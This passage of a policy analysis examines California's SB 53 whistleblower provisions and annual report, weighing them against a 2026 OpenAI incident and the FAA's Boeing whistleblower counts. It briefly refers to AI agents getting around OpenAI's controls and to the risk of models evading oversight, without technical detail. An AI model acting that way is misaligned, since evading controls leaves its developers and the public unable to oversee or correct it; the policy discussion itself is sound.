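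Most of this would need legislation, and Becerra and the new Legislature are free to ignore it. The headline proposals don't mention whistleblowers, but they would affect the annual report because every new duty in SB 53's transparency chapter would add to the violations that covered employees can disclose. If developers had to monitor models in training, for example, employees could report a failure to do so, and disclosures could rise even if companies behaved no worse.

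### Whether an employee's disclosure played a part

No public evidence shows that a covered employee's disclosure contributed to the state's response. The Associated Press, Xinhua, Smalley and Mission Local don't mention one. The complaint's opening pages quote current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of losing control of AI, but don't attribute the quotation to a disclosure under SB 53. They present Hugging Face as the source of the alert, based on OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

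An employee may still have come forward. The Attorney General has good reason to keep quiet about a confidential source, particularly during a lawsuit against that person's employer. The first annual report might count such a disclosure without revealing any connection to the case.

OpenAI allowed the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it handled the problem. An employee who had followed the response since May could have told the Attorney General what the investigation left out.

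#### A warning before July

Suppose an OpenAI safety researcher had called the Attorney General on June 1, 2026, to warn that agents were getting around the company's controls. Her disclosure would have qualified as a warning of danger only if she had reasonable cause to foresee a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 requires. The hack that followed was much smaller, and Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

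She would have had a better chance if she could have described a violation. A large frontier developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, so a broken commitment in that part of OpenAI's framework would have counted as one. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI criticized SB 53 for not protecting people who warn only of the risk of a critical safety incident, even when they use internal channels. It argued that protecting them could help prevent incidents as well as get them reported.

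If her disclosure had qualified, it would have added one to the total in the annual report. The report would have been due seven months after her call and more than five months after OpenAI's own announcement. A breakdown by subject might not have shown her warning, because a range such as "0 to 2" for loss of control would be the same with or without it. Lawmakers wouldn't have learned the company's name from either figure.

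| Route from a call on June 1 | What officials could learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | One more disclosure in an anonymous total | January 1, 2027 |
| Full disclosure sent to the Legislature, the Governor or a state agency | The company, the type of failure and her reasons for concern | Possibly June or July 2026, after an initial review |
| Investigation by the Attorney General | The same, plus any internal records the office could obtain | Weeks or months, depending on the company's cooperation |

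Only the last two could have helped before the hack. Both depended on a quick review, and the department's requested funding for this work didn't begin until July. Even with a full disclosure, lawmakers couldn't have passed an ordinary bill in time. They might have questioned the company or asked OES to look into the matter, and either could have led OpenAI to check its systems sooner.

### The named counts on Boeing

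In one case at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the public could see both the number of whistleblower reports and the company's name. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. FAA figures showed 11 whistleblower reports about Boeing in all of 2023 and more than 100 in the first months of 2024.

The FAA could name Boeing with little risk to any one person because the company had about 170,000 employees. Frontier developers have so few covered employees that California's exclusions would rule out the same comparison in most years.

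The Senate's investigation of Boeing was well under way when news organizations reported the FAA's striking figures in June 2024. On April 17, a Senate subcommittee had taken public testimony from Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer who alleged that the company had taken shortcuts in assembling its 787 aircraft. His testimony gave senators a named witness and a specific allegation, which a count could not provide. The subcommittee questioned Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, on June 18.

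Congress had already passed its major law on Boeing's failures in December 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The law tightened the FAA's oversight of aircraft certification and extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. Congress also renewed the FAA's authority in May 2024, but it had been working on that bill since 2023. The counts may have added to the pressure on Boeing, but the crashes, the panel and the testimony better explain what Congress did.

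California's experience in 2026 was similar. Officials responded without any statistics from SB 53 to an event with a named company and a known victim. These are only two cases, and both involved events too dramatic to ignore. Annual figures might matter more in years without such an event.

### Evidence for a new law, or a reason to wait

Supporters of SB 53's approach argue that the state should collect evidence first and legislate as problems appear. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." In the act's findings, the Legislature also anticipates further laws if smaller companies' models become dangerous.

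The annual report could fill a gap in that evidence. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Incident reports couldn't show this, because a company can break its framework without causing an incident. In *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the Center for AI Safety predicted that state authorities would have to rely on whistleblowers to learn whether companies were complying. Even one disclosure that the Attorney General's staff substantiated would give Bauer-Kahan part of an answer.

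But the yearly update that SB 53 requires is narrower than Gallegos's remark suggests. The Department of Technology must make recommendations on three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. It doesn't have to examine the definition of a critical safety incident, which kept the Hugging Face hack out of the state's reporting system, or the definition of a covered employee. The Attorney General could partly fill this gap by choosing to advise on those two definitions.

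Critics believe waiting for evidence does too much harm. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote that state's AI safety law, told Mission Local that governments should plan for an attack before it happens. A former OpenAI employee estimated "very roughly" that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put state AI policy about two years ahead. Calvin argued it would have let California start on mandatory audits and duties to prevent losses of control.

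The dates support part of this criticism. The first official figures on whistleblowers are due more than two years after the veto, and the hack happened in between. The totals will probably be in the single digits, so a trend may take several more years to appear. A legislator who opposes a bill could use each edition as a reason to wait for the next one, and a company could present a low total as proof of compliance.

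SB 1047 would not necessarily have prevented the hack. Wiener believes it would have covered the incident, but no court or agency ever applied the bill. Two members of Congress who had opposed it, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they didn't regret it, and Khanna said the federal government was better placed to regulate the problem. Newsom's supporters can also point out that the state issued an executive order less than two months after OpenAI's announcement.

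Much of the disagreement is about how strong the evidence must be before lawmakers act. The annual report will mostly delay action if they require a statistical trend, but it could speed action up if they accept confirmed cases, since one substantiated breach is enough to expose a weakness in the law.

The Legislature could reduce the risk of delay by deciding how it will respond before it sees the numbers. It could hold a public hearing each January on the reports from the Attorney General, OES and the Department of Technology, and ask the Attorney General to explain any substantiated violation as fully as the exclusions allow. It could also require the Attorney General to tell the leaders of both houses, within a set time, about any substantiated violation that endangers life, without identifying the employee. This would turn an optional power into a duty for the most serious cases, so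 lawmakers wouldn't have to wait for the next annual report to hear about them.
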